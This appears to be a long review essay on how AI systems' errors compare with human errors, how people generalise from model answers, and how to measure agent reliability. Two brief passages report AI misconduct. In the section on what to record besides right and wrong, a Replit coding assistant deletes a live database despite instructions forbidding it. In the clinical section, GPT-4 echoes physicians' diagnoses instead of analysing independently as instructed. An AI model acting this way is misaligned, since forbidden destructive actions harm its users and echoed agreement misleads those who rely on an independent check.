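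In the 150 primary-care cases in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all put the right diagnosis first in 70 cases, and all five missed it in eight. In seven of those eight, every physician who answered missed it as well. This suggests that people and models can all miss the same small group of cases and still err on different cases among the rest. When everyone disagrees with the reference diagnosis, however, the reference may be wrong, or the written case may omit something that a doctor at the bedside would have noticed. An auditor would need to re-examine those cases before calling them shared errors.

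The clearest comparison outside medicine uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applies it to a new grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people's success on 400 puzzles with that of two language models, one of them run at three levels of reasoning effort. The study ranked the puzzles by success rate for people and for each of the four model configurations, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each configuration at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the configurations agreed with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Some of the agreement between configurations is unsurprising, since three of the four were the same model,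 but a puzzle's difficulty for people was a weak guide to its difficulty for a model.

### Whether the mistakes are of the same kind

The best-known case that AI errors are strange comes from the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They write that human errors come at the edges of a person's knowledge and in clusters, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. A language model's mistakes seem to them to be spread evenly over all topics, so a model might be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to state that cabbages eat goats. They warn that a business that sees a model analyse what makes a product profitable can't be sure that it won't make basic errors about what money is.

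The essay offers no measurements. The ARC results support half of its argument. The models' failures don't follow which tasks people find difficult, so they look random to a person. But they aren't random, since one model's failures help predict another's.

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict Schneier and Sanders more directly, because it found that model errors cluster tightly. The researchers collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students to 14 mathematics problems, and had a range of language models write 224 answers to the same problems while posing as students. Human experts marked both sets. Another model then placed each faulty passage in a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The models' errors lay closer to their neighbours (an average distance of 0.11, against 0.18 for the students) and were best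 divided into 27 compact groups, while the students' errors formed six loose ones. But a model pretending to be a weak student may not err as it would when trying its best, and 224 exam answers from a school may well be more varied than the output of a limited set of models. The study also compared models with students, not experts.

Still, the two claims are compatible, because Schneier and Sanders are writing about topics, while Mao and colleagues measured types of mistake. A model could misread a condition in a trigonometry question, a tax calculation and a recipe, making the same type of mistake across unrelated topics.

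Other researchers find that people and models make the same types of mistake. LeGris and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer to an ARC puzzle. They started from a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model propose small edits to it. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that the person or model had given. They found such a program for about half of the human errors and 51 to 63 per cent of the models' errors. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits only two of the three examples.

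People and models both tended to settle for rules that were too simple or that explained only some of the examples. Both most often went wrong by basing the answer on the wrong feature of the objects, as in the rightmost-shape example. This mistake accounted for 45 per cent of the human errors that the method could reconstruct and for 43 to 64 per cent of the models' errors. The method searches only near the correct rule, so it cannot reconstruct half of the errors, which probably include any truly bizarre answers.

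People and language models also make similar errors in everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. People were right 71 per cent of the time, and trivial changes in wording threw off both people and models. Both did well when Ali turned on the stove with the soup on it, but badly when the soup was on the table, where it would keep cooling. Inattention doesn't fully explain the people's errors, because participants in a second group tended to repeat theirs when they saw the same question again, and some defended them.

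The model whose pattern of errors best matched the human one was fairly weak, with 61 per cent accuracy. The strongest models, at 87 and 90 per cent, were more accurate than the human participants, but their errors were less similar to human errors. The systems an organisation would most want to use may therefore make the least human-like errors. Both experiments tested members of the public, and trained experts may make different errors.

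These results are consistent if we distinguish the type of error from the cases in which it occurs. People and models can make the same type of error, such as relying on a conspicuous but irrelevant feature, on different puzzles because different features are conspicuous to them. Amoei and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where the term *anchoring* is used for both clinicians and language models. Clinicians fix on a first impression, while models may anchor because of the order in which the prompt presents the facts. Knowing the type of error helps a hospital design a check, such as asking for evidence against the leading diagnosis, but does not identify which patients need that check.

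### How large the errors are and what gives them away

Two judges can make errors equally often but do very different amounts of damage. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of errors as well as their number. It reused a 2016 competition for teams of PhD-level statisticians. Each team had written one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets that the team could not see. The organisers knew the true effects because they had generated the data. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model for programming, 20 separate times.

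Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight performed about as well as the middle-ranking human entries, and none matched the best human entries. Five went badly wrong, two of them with typical errors above 100 billion standard deviations of the outcome, on a scale where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. The causes were subtle conceptual mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the observations with the most estimation error. The model's results varied so much that an average over its 20 attempts would describe none of them. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, since a statistician who drafted 20 programs would have submitted only the best, whereas Perrett and colleagues scored everything the model wrote. But a user who asks once and accepts the answer doesn't choose the best of several attempts either.

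Less extreme errors can be more dangerous because they are easier to miss. Any statistician would notice an estimate in the billions, but a hurried reader could accept the numbers from another program, which was about three standard deviations too low on average, still a gross error. The programs' reported uncertainty ranges gave poor warning of these errors. One program missed the true effect by an average of 1.7 billion standard deviations, while its ranges were 234,000 wide on average. Several of the human entries also gave ranges that were too narrow, though they were generally closer to the true effect.

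Many safeguards rely on knowing when people tend to make mistakes. Schneier and Sanders note that casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and that surgical teams count their instruments before closing the patient. Counting works no matter who left an instrument behind, but rotation helps only with workers who get tired. Doctors' errors are linked to fatigue, burnout and the diagnoses they have seen recently, whereas research that Amoei and colleagues cite found that a model's accuracy can change when the same clinical facts appear in a different order.

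Schneier and Sanders observe that a person who fails at calculus is also likely to say "I don't know" to other calculus questions, while a language model sounds as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. How much a system's stated confidence can still help differs between systems and has to be measured.

Reviewers can't count on AI mistakes looking odd. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors on the same puzzle, using the reconstructed rules. The classifiers did fairly well for the less accurate model configurations, but were not reliably better than chance for the two that outperformed people. Amoei and colleagues warn that an invented reference reads much like a real one. They recommend that reviewers look harder at cases with features that tend to go with model failure, such as unsupported citations, agreement with an unsafe premise or different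 answers on repeated runs, and at rare, atypical or urgent cases.

### Errors shared with copies, other models and colleagues

Two copies of one model have the same training and therefore the same gaps, but they don't always give the same answer. Perrett and colleagues' 20 programs came from one model and one set of instructions. Although their quality ranged from respectable to absurd, 19 of them used one of two general approaches, and none used Bayesian additive regression trees, which have consistently done well on this kind of problem. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which people would not tolerate. Combining the answers should remove mistakes that vary between attempts, but it can't add a method that none of the attempts used.

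Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. For a second set of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low standard, because a well-written question has a tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. But agreement also depended on the models. It was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying design, and between accurate models even when they came from different companies. One pair, from the companies Google and Writer, gave the same wrong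 answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models using their own measure. They grouped models by accuracy, compared each only with models from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Together with Studdiford and Lupyan's result, this suggests that stronger models err more like one another and, at least in everyday reasoning, less like people. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this conclusion is tentative. If it holds, a human checker would become more useful as models improve, and a second model less useful.

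Shared errors also distort track records when one model judges another's answers, as is common among developers. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrates more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues give an example involving Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a Meta model correct on 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored against the true answers, the small Qwen model got 41 per cent and the Meta model got 51 per cent.

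A human answer key has the same defect. If the hospital in the invented audit had treated the clinician's diagnosis as correct, it would have counted 80 of the model's correct answers as errors. It would also have missed up to 15 real errors where the model and the clinician gave the same wrong answer, and these are the errors most likely to reach a patient.

A reliable answer key should remove much of the problem, but not all of it. Mao and colleagues gave their AI graders a reference solution and a marking scheme, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro was still at least two points off on 29 per cent of the students' answers and 13 per cent of the models' answers. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, none of the marks was that far off. An AI grader may therefore grade people's work less reliably than its performance on other models' work suggests.

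When many organisations rely on similar models, the models' errors can harm the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, all 20 would reject about 0.3 per cent of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. Careful human recruiters would presumably also have rejected some of those applicants as unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm.

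People also tend to make the same errors. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer* (2025), participants working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 75.6 per cent of the time. Committees assembled from the participants' answers were right only 70.5 per cent of the time, a gain of about a third of what was possible. Participants who had AI help during the task shared fewer mistakes, so using the same system doesn't always make people err alike. A fair test of an AI adviser would compare it with the second human opinion it might replace, which is also far from independent of the first.

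Independence can also disappear once a doctor and a model start working together. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. One group consulted the model from the start. A second group worked out their own answers first, then pasted them into the model with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. Physicians scored 85 per cent when the model went first and 82 per cent when it went second, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third group, using only conventional resources, scored 75 per cent.

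The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that the model seemed not to be following the instruction to work independently. Everett and colleagues then checked how often its list of possible diagnoses included all of those the physician had proposed. Amoei and colleagues report the results from the version published in 2026. In a sample of 58 cases, the model reproduced the physician's full list 48 per cent of the time when it answered second and 3 per cent when it answered first. The analysis was unplanned and the sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. When the model answered second, its agreement would therefore often have repeated the physician's opinion rather than independently confirmed it.

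AI recommendations can also influence clinicians. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. They recommend that clinicians write down their own judgement first, and that hospitals send disagreements to a second clinician who has not taken part. The hospital should later count the four outcomes again on cases from actual practice. Given Everett and colleagues' finding, the model must not see the clinician's judgement either.

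The last condition matters for the clinic's 300 cases because the assistant works from patients' notes, where doctors often write down what they suspect. If the notes already contained the right diagnosis, the doctors deserve credit for some of the assistant's successes. The evaluator could check this by removing the doctors' suspicions from a sample of the notes and running the assistant on them again.

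## Predicting performance on new tasks from answers already seen

A clinic whose AI assistant has diagnosed 300 patients without a serious error may ask it to suggest doses, or to diagnose illnesses that none of the 300 had. Nobody has checked the assistant on that work, so the clinic has to infer how well it will do from the answers already seen. People often make this kind of inference about one another, but researchers have only recently begun to measure how well it works for language models, and whether a formal method can do better.

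### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people use to make these predictions the *human generalization function*. A person starts with a prior belief b(x | f), between 0 and 1, that a model f will answer question x correctly. After seeing how the model answers a different question, x′, the person revises this belief to b(x | x′, f). A correct answer in college physics may raise someone's confidence in the model's elementary mathematics without changing their opinion of its knowledge of Japanese literature. The person then chooses tasks for the model, for example by giving it every question on which their belief exceeds 90 per cent.

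A model's accuracy in use therefore depends on which questions people give it as well as on its answers:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the fraction of the questions people give to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), every model gets the same mix, so a model that is right wherever its rival is right can never score lower. In use, the mix depends on the model, so such a model can score lower.

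Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can both answer every arithmetic question. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who tries A finds that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, so its answers are always right in practice. A user who sees B succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, B is right only two-thirds of the time, even though it is at least as good as A on every question. The user's reasoning would have been sound for a student, since hardly anyone learns multivariable calculus without first learning single-variable calculus.

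With 100 questions of each kind, B still gives twice as many correct answers as A, 200 against 100, but it also gives 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models serve their users equally well. If it does more harm, A is better. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models where one is right wherever the other is, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some pattern of human choices makes the weaker model more accurate in use.

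The proof shows only that this is possible, so the researchers tested whether it happens in practice with a survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. For each of 15 pairs of questions, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered the other, and then gave a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, which cover academic subjects, professional knowledge and reasoning puzzles.

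For most pairs chosen at random, respondents didn't change their estimate, so the researchers steered later rounds towards pairs that a program predicted would lead to a change. A model trained on the judgements predicts that people revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 per cent of the time on average) than after a right one (32 per cent). For example, seeing an AI system answer a basic question about colour correctly is unlikely to affect beliefs about how it will do on a hard chemistry question, but seeing it fail the colour question often will.

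People's generalisations were systematic. The best predictor of whether someone would change their mind was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. Its AUROC was 0.81, meaning it had an 81% chance of ranking a random pair of questions that changed people's beliefs above a random pair that did not. Random guessing scores 0.5, and GPT-4, which saw only ten examples, scored 0.64.

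Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score is higher when people believe in answers that turn out right and doubt answers that turn out wrong. A weight on the wrong answers represents how serious mistakes are. Equal weights describe a user who relies on the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, and a weight of 99 describes one who wants to be 99 per cent sure. With equal weights, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model, had the lowest, 0.466. With a weight of 99, GPT-4 came last at 0.379 and Alpaca came first at 0.392.

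The reversal is real in the data but small. At a weight of 99, almost all of the score comes from questions that the model got wrong, so the score is close to the average doubt that people would have had about those questions. This suggests that people would have given any of the models a little over a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it was about to get wrong. There is good evidence that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people see where it would fail. The claim that it made their predictions worse rests on a gap of about one percentage point, although the researchers saw a similar pattern with another scoring rule.

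The survey covers what people conclude from a single answer, but users of a real system see many, and Vafa and colleagues note that people's rules may change as they learn more about language models. The study appeared in 2024, so its eight models are old, and there seems to be no published replication on later ones. Newer models would get many of those questions right, but they still fail in ways that mislead people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites research on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model may define metaphor correctly but be unable to pick out the metaphors in a set of texts.

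In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it, and never fully learned the agents' different strengths and weaknesses.

### The same system with a different mix of cases

People who give a system new tasks change the mix of cases it meets. The mix can also change while the task keeps its name, and then even an accurate figure for past performance may be a poor forecast. Suppose a diagnostic assistant is right about 99 per cent of patients with common illnesses and 60 per cent of patients with rare ones. At a clinic where 5 per cent of patients have a rare illness, its accuracy is

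0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97%.

At a specialist hospital where half of the patients have a rare illness, it is

0.50 × 99% + 0.50 × 60% = 79.5%.

The assistant is the same. An evaluator at the hospital who knew only the 97 per cent figure would expect three mistakes in every 100 patients but find about twenty.

An evaluator who knew the accuracy for each group could calculate the overall accuracy for any mix, as in the two sums above. But a short record contains few cases from the smaller group. In 300 cases at the clinic, only about 15 patients would have a rare illness. If the assistant got nine of the 15 right, matching its true accuracy of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy on rare illnesses would run from 32 to 84 per cent. Its accuracy at the hospital could then be anywhere between about 66 and 91 per cent, even if its accuracy on common illnesses were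 known exactly.

The 1 per cent upper bound on the assistant's serious failure rate likewise holds only for patients like those at the clinic. If only 15 of the 300 had a rare illness, the upper bound for rare illnesses is 18 per cent. At a hospital where half of the patients have rare illnesses, the assistant could make a serious error on 9 per cent of all patients and still be consistent with its record on those 15 cases.

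Waiting for more patients would be slow, since the clinic would have to check 6,000 ordinary cases to accumulate 300 rare ones. It would do better to collect rare cases from other hospitals or its archive and report the two groups separately. This works only if the evaluator's groups reflect differences in the assistant's accuracy. Doctors would naturally sort patients by how difficult they find the cases, which may not match the assistant's pattern of errors. Accuracy within each group can also change in a new setting, for example because staff write their notes differently, and reweighting the groups can't correct for that.

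### What people do after they see mistakes, and when they miss them

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested how broadly people generalise from a single failure. In 13 preregistered studies, 3,724 participants learned of failures by AI systems or by people in public services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalised the failures of algorithms more broadly than those of humans. For example, if one authority's program wrongly refuses someone a benefit, people come to doubt other programs more than they would doubt other officials after a clerk's mistake. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as an outside group whose members are much alike.

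Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often give the same wrong answer, so some of this generalisation is justified. But two systems may share little beyond the label "AI". The clinic's assistant and a program that detects benefit fraud were probably trained on different data for different jobs, so a scandal about the program is weak evidence about the assistant.

People also judge a mistake by how easy the task looks to them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites evidence that people seem to use their own eyesight as a guide to what a system can see, and that they distrust a detector and underestimate its reliability when it misses something in an image they find easy. A doctor who misses an obvious fracture has probably missed subtle ones too, but the same inference is much less reliable for an AI system,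 because what is hard for it differs from what is hard for people.

People who trust an AI system less do not always use it less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage use more than errors on hard ones. This was partly because Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, had found that people lower their estimate of a system's accuracy after it fails an easy task. Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The auction rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought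 the chance was worth.

Bids averaged 27 cents after participants had seen one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of task made no significant difference to bids, which averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones. However, failures on simple diagrams did lower what participants said they expected from AI.

The bids also differed less than the record warranted. They were 1.3 times as high after one failure in ten as after five. A participant who expected the same failure rate to continue should have bid 1.8 times as much (0.9 divided by 0.5). Participants' own chance of writing a bad description doesn't explain the gap, because it would lower both bids in proportion.

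Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about being able to tell where a tool fails than about whether it fails where a human would. People don't mind that a calculator can't hold a conversation, for example. In their experiment, the failures all fell at one end of the difficulty scale, so participants may have learned the pattern quickly. An AI assistant whose failures are scattered among patients in ways that doctors can't anticipate might well put doctors off more, or it might do more harm because they keep relying on it.

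In both studies participants knew when the system had failed, but doctors working on a case often don't. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, studied this situation. It gave 44 physicians with training in AI six invented cases to diagnose, and they could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the other's.

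According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the model, and those who received flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. This appears to be the trial that Amoei and colleagues cite for a loss of 14 to 18 percentage points. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial measures how physicians respond to bad advice, not how often GPT-4o gives it. But it suggests that doctors will still adopt some of the system's mistakes even when they are free to ignore it and have been trained to question it.

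A short run of successes may make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

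Ten successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, and the suggestions that followed were wrong 30 per cent of the time. The record the radiologists had seen was a nearly worthless guide to the rest of the session. The study compares correct with incorrect suggestions, so it does not show how much of the effect came from those first ten cases, and no actual AI produced the suggestions. Still, the experienced radiologists did better for a reason that applies elsewhere, which is that they could judge more of the mammograms themselves and so depended less on guessing whether the system's past success would continue.

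### Predicting success on questions nobody has tried

If people are poor at predicting where a system will succeed, a statistical method might do better. The problem is old in educational testing, where examiners want to know how a student would do on questions that the student has not sat. Their standard tool, *item response theory*, assigns each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict success:

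P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

In a logistic model, the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly depends on the test-taker's ability, the question's difficulty, and a slope, s, that describes how sharply the chance rises as ability overtakes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. If s is 1, a test-taker whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88 per cent chance, and one whose ability is two units below has a 12 per cent chance. Statisticians estimate ability, difficulty and slope together from a large table of who answered which question correctly.

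The method can predict how a new model will do on an old question after the model has answered a few others. It can't predict performance on a question that no test-taker has attempted, because that question has no estimated difficulty. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) note this limitation in *PredictaBoard*, and in a clinic it applies to every new patient. The basic form also assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for every test-taker. If the model finds different questions hard from the people who supplied the answers, as happened with the ARC puzzles, difficulties estimated from those people's answers will give misleading predictions for the model.

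A second approach is to work out from a question's content what it demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but takes no more skill at arithmetic. A question scores from 0 to 5 or more on each scale. In a well-known psychological test, a child is told that Sally put a marble in a basket and Anne moved it to a box while Sally was away, and is asked where Sally will look for it. This question might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

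GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale, defined as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. These abilities can be compared with the demands of any new question. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Unlike item response theory, the method needs no other model's answers and no earlier attempts at the question. A model with a reasoning ability of 4 can be expected to fail half of the questions at level 4, so a clinic would want to give it only questions well below its listed abilities.

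Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model, which they call an *assessor*, to estimate each language model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's demand scores and a score for how hard it is to guess. On new questions from tasks that had appeared in its training, the assessor had an average AUROC of 0.84, weighted toward the more accurate language models. This fell to 0.81 when they left whole tasks out of training and to 0.75 when they left out whole benchmarks. The average gap between predicted and actual success also grew, from 1 percentage point on familiar tasks to 4 on new benchmarks.

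Two other methods predicted success directly from the wording of the questions. One, a language model trained to do this, matched the demand scales on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new ones. The other used a simpler numerical summary of the words and fell from 0.81 on familiar tasks to 0.74 on new ones. Both dropped steeply on new benchmarks. Scoring what a question demands therefore seems to transfer to unfamiliar material better than learning which wordings go with failure, though it does not transfer completely.

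AUROC fell most on new benchmarks for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in their collection, which has too few questions that are too hard for the strongest models and leaves many combinations of demands untested. The larger drops may be the most relevant, because most of today's strongest systems are reasoning models, as was OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study.

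*Nature* published the work in April 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports that the method predicts success on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure calls for some care, because the 2025 preprint gives these two models AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and an AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that come true. The summary is more useful on the mix of cases. It reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on reasoning tests that make low demands and below 15 per cent on harder ones.

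*PredictaBoard* gives a less favourable picture. Pacchiardi and colleagues built it to measure how predictable language models are, and they illustrate why this matters with an example of two driverless cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other misses fewer overall but at random. The first is safer because a human can take over at night.

One study paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, making 492 pairs. The assessors saw only the wording of a question, never the model's answer, and trained on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Most did little better than guessing on further questions from the same benchmark, and some did worse. The best had AUROCs near 0.7. Results were weaker still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that the assessors had not seen.

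The demand scales do not explain the whole gap between the two studies. Even the simple wording-based assessor in Zhou and colleagues' study reached 0.81 on familiar tasks, and no similar assessor in *PredictaBoard* came close. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions. A collection drawn from 20 benchmarks contains some types of question that a given model nearly always passes and others that it nearly always fails, so recognising the type is a good clue to the result. That clue is missing within a single hard benchmark. A clinic's cases are probably more like a single benchmark, since they all ask for a diagnosis from notes and test results.

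Pacchiardi and colleagues also measure what they call the predictably valid region. An assessor rejects the questions it expects the model to get wrong until the model reaches a target accuracy on the rest, and the region is the share of questions that remains. At a target of 80 per cent, the best pairs of assessor and model kept a good share of the questions, which is unsurprising because the best model was already right on 75 per cent of them. At 90 per cent the share dropped sharply, and beyond 95 per cent it was close to zero for every pair. More questions would remain with a more accurate model, but these assessors could not identify a large set of questions on which a model was almost certain to be right.

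The main theories of generalisation in machine learning assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. When they don't, no mathematical guarantee is available in general, as Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*. The clinic could still use an assessor to choose which of the assistant's diagnoses a doctor should check first. If the assessor is wrong, the doctor loses a little time checking a sound diagnosis. Using it to decide which diagnoses no doctor needs to see would require much better predictions, tested on the clinic's own patients.

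## What to record besides right and wrong

Two AI systems can get the same share of cases right, which is how people usually sum up a system's record, and still deserve quite different reputations. Suppose a clinic tries two diagnostic assistants, each right about 90 per cent of its patients. The first is always wrong about one group of illnesses, which a tenth of the patients have, and never wrong about anything else. The second is wrong one time in ten whatever the illness. The first is safer because a doctor can take over the patients it is known to fail.

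Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) that manage an organisation's files. Both complete 80 per cent of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, and somebody corrects it in seconds. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. In a real case, a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

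### How often a system succeeds every time

An evaluator can tell the two diagnostic assistants apart by running each several times on the same patients. The first diagnoses each patient correctly either every time or never, so it is right in five runs out of five for 90 per cent of patients. If the second assistant's runs are independent, its chance of diagnosing a given patient correctly all five times is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. Researchers write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one does as pass@k.

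| | Always fails on the same tenth of patients | Fails one time in ten on every patient |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Right on all five runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
| Right on at least one of five runs (pass@5) | 90% | 99.999% |

The gap appears only when the same case comes up again, since each assistant has a 59 per cent chance of getting five different patients, picked at random, all right. Cases do repeat, because different people make the same request. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, although the request and the policy are identical. One customer then gets a refund that another in the same position is denied, and the airline may face legal claims. The more forgiving measure, pass@k, suits work in which somebody can pick out the good attempt, such as writing a program that a developer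 tests before using.

Few evaluators collect the data for either measure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticizes much related work for reporting only first-attempt success, often from a single run, and rarely giving the number of runs.

Even ten runs give only a rough estimate. If c of n runs succeeded, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tests agents on simulated tasks, gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2 per cent, which the paper presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But a system with a true success rate of 80 per cent would satisfy eight users in a row 17 per cent of the time (0.8^8). The formula is correct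 on average over many batches of ten runs, because it gives 20 per cent after nine successes and 100 per cent after ten, but the estimate from one batch can be far off. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives a standard error for the matching estimate of pass@k. If evaluators record the counts, here eight successes in ten runs, anyone can redo the calculation.

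*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solved on every run, on some runs and on none. These labels are less reliable when there are fewer runs. With five runs, a task that the agent fails one time in ten will be labelled as solved on every run 59 per cent of the time.

### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1.

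Consistency is the first concern. For T tasks, where p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeeded on task t, outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

The variance of a result that is either a success or a failure is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the two are equally likely. The consistency formula divides each task's variance by 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all or none succeed, 0.36 if four or one succeed, and 0.04 if three or two do. An agent that always fails therefore has perfect consistency, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. Five runs are also too few to measure an erratic agent's consistency accurately. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it will average 0.2.

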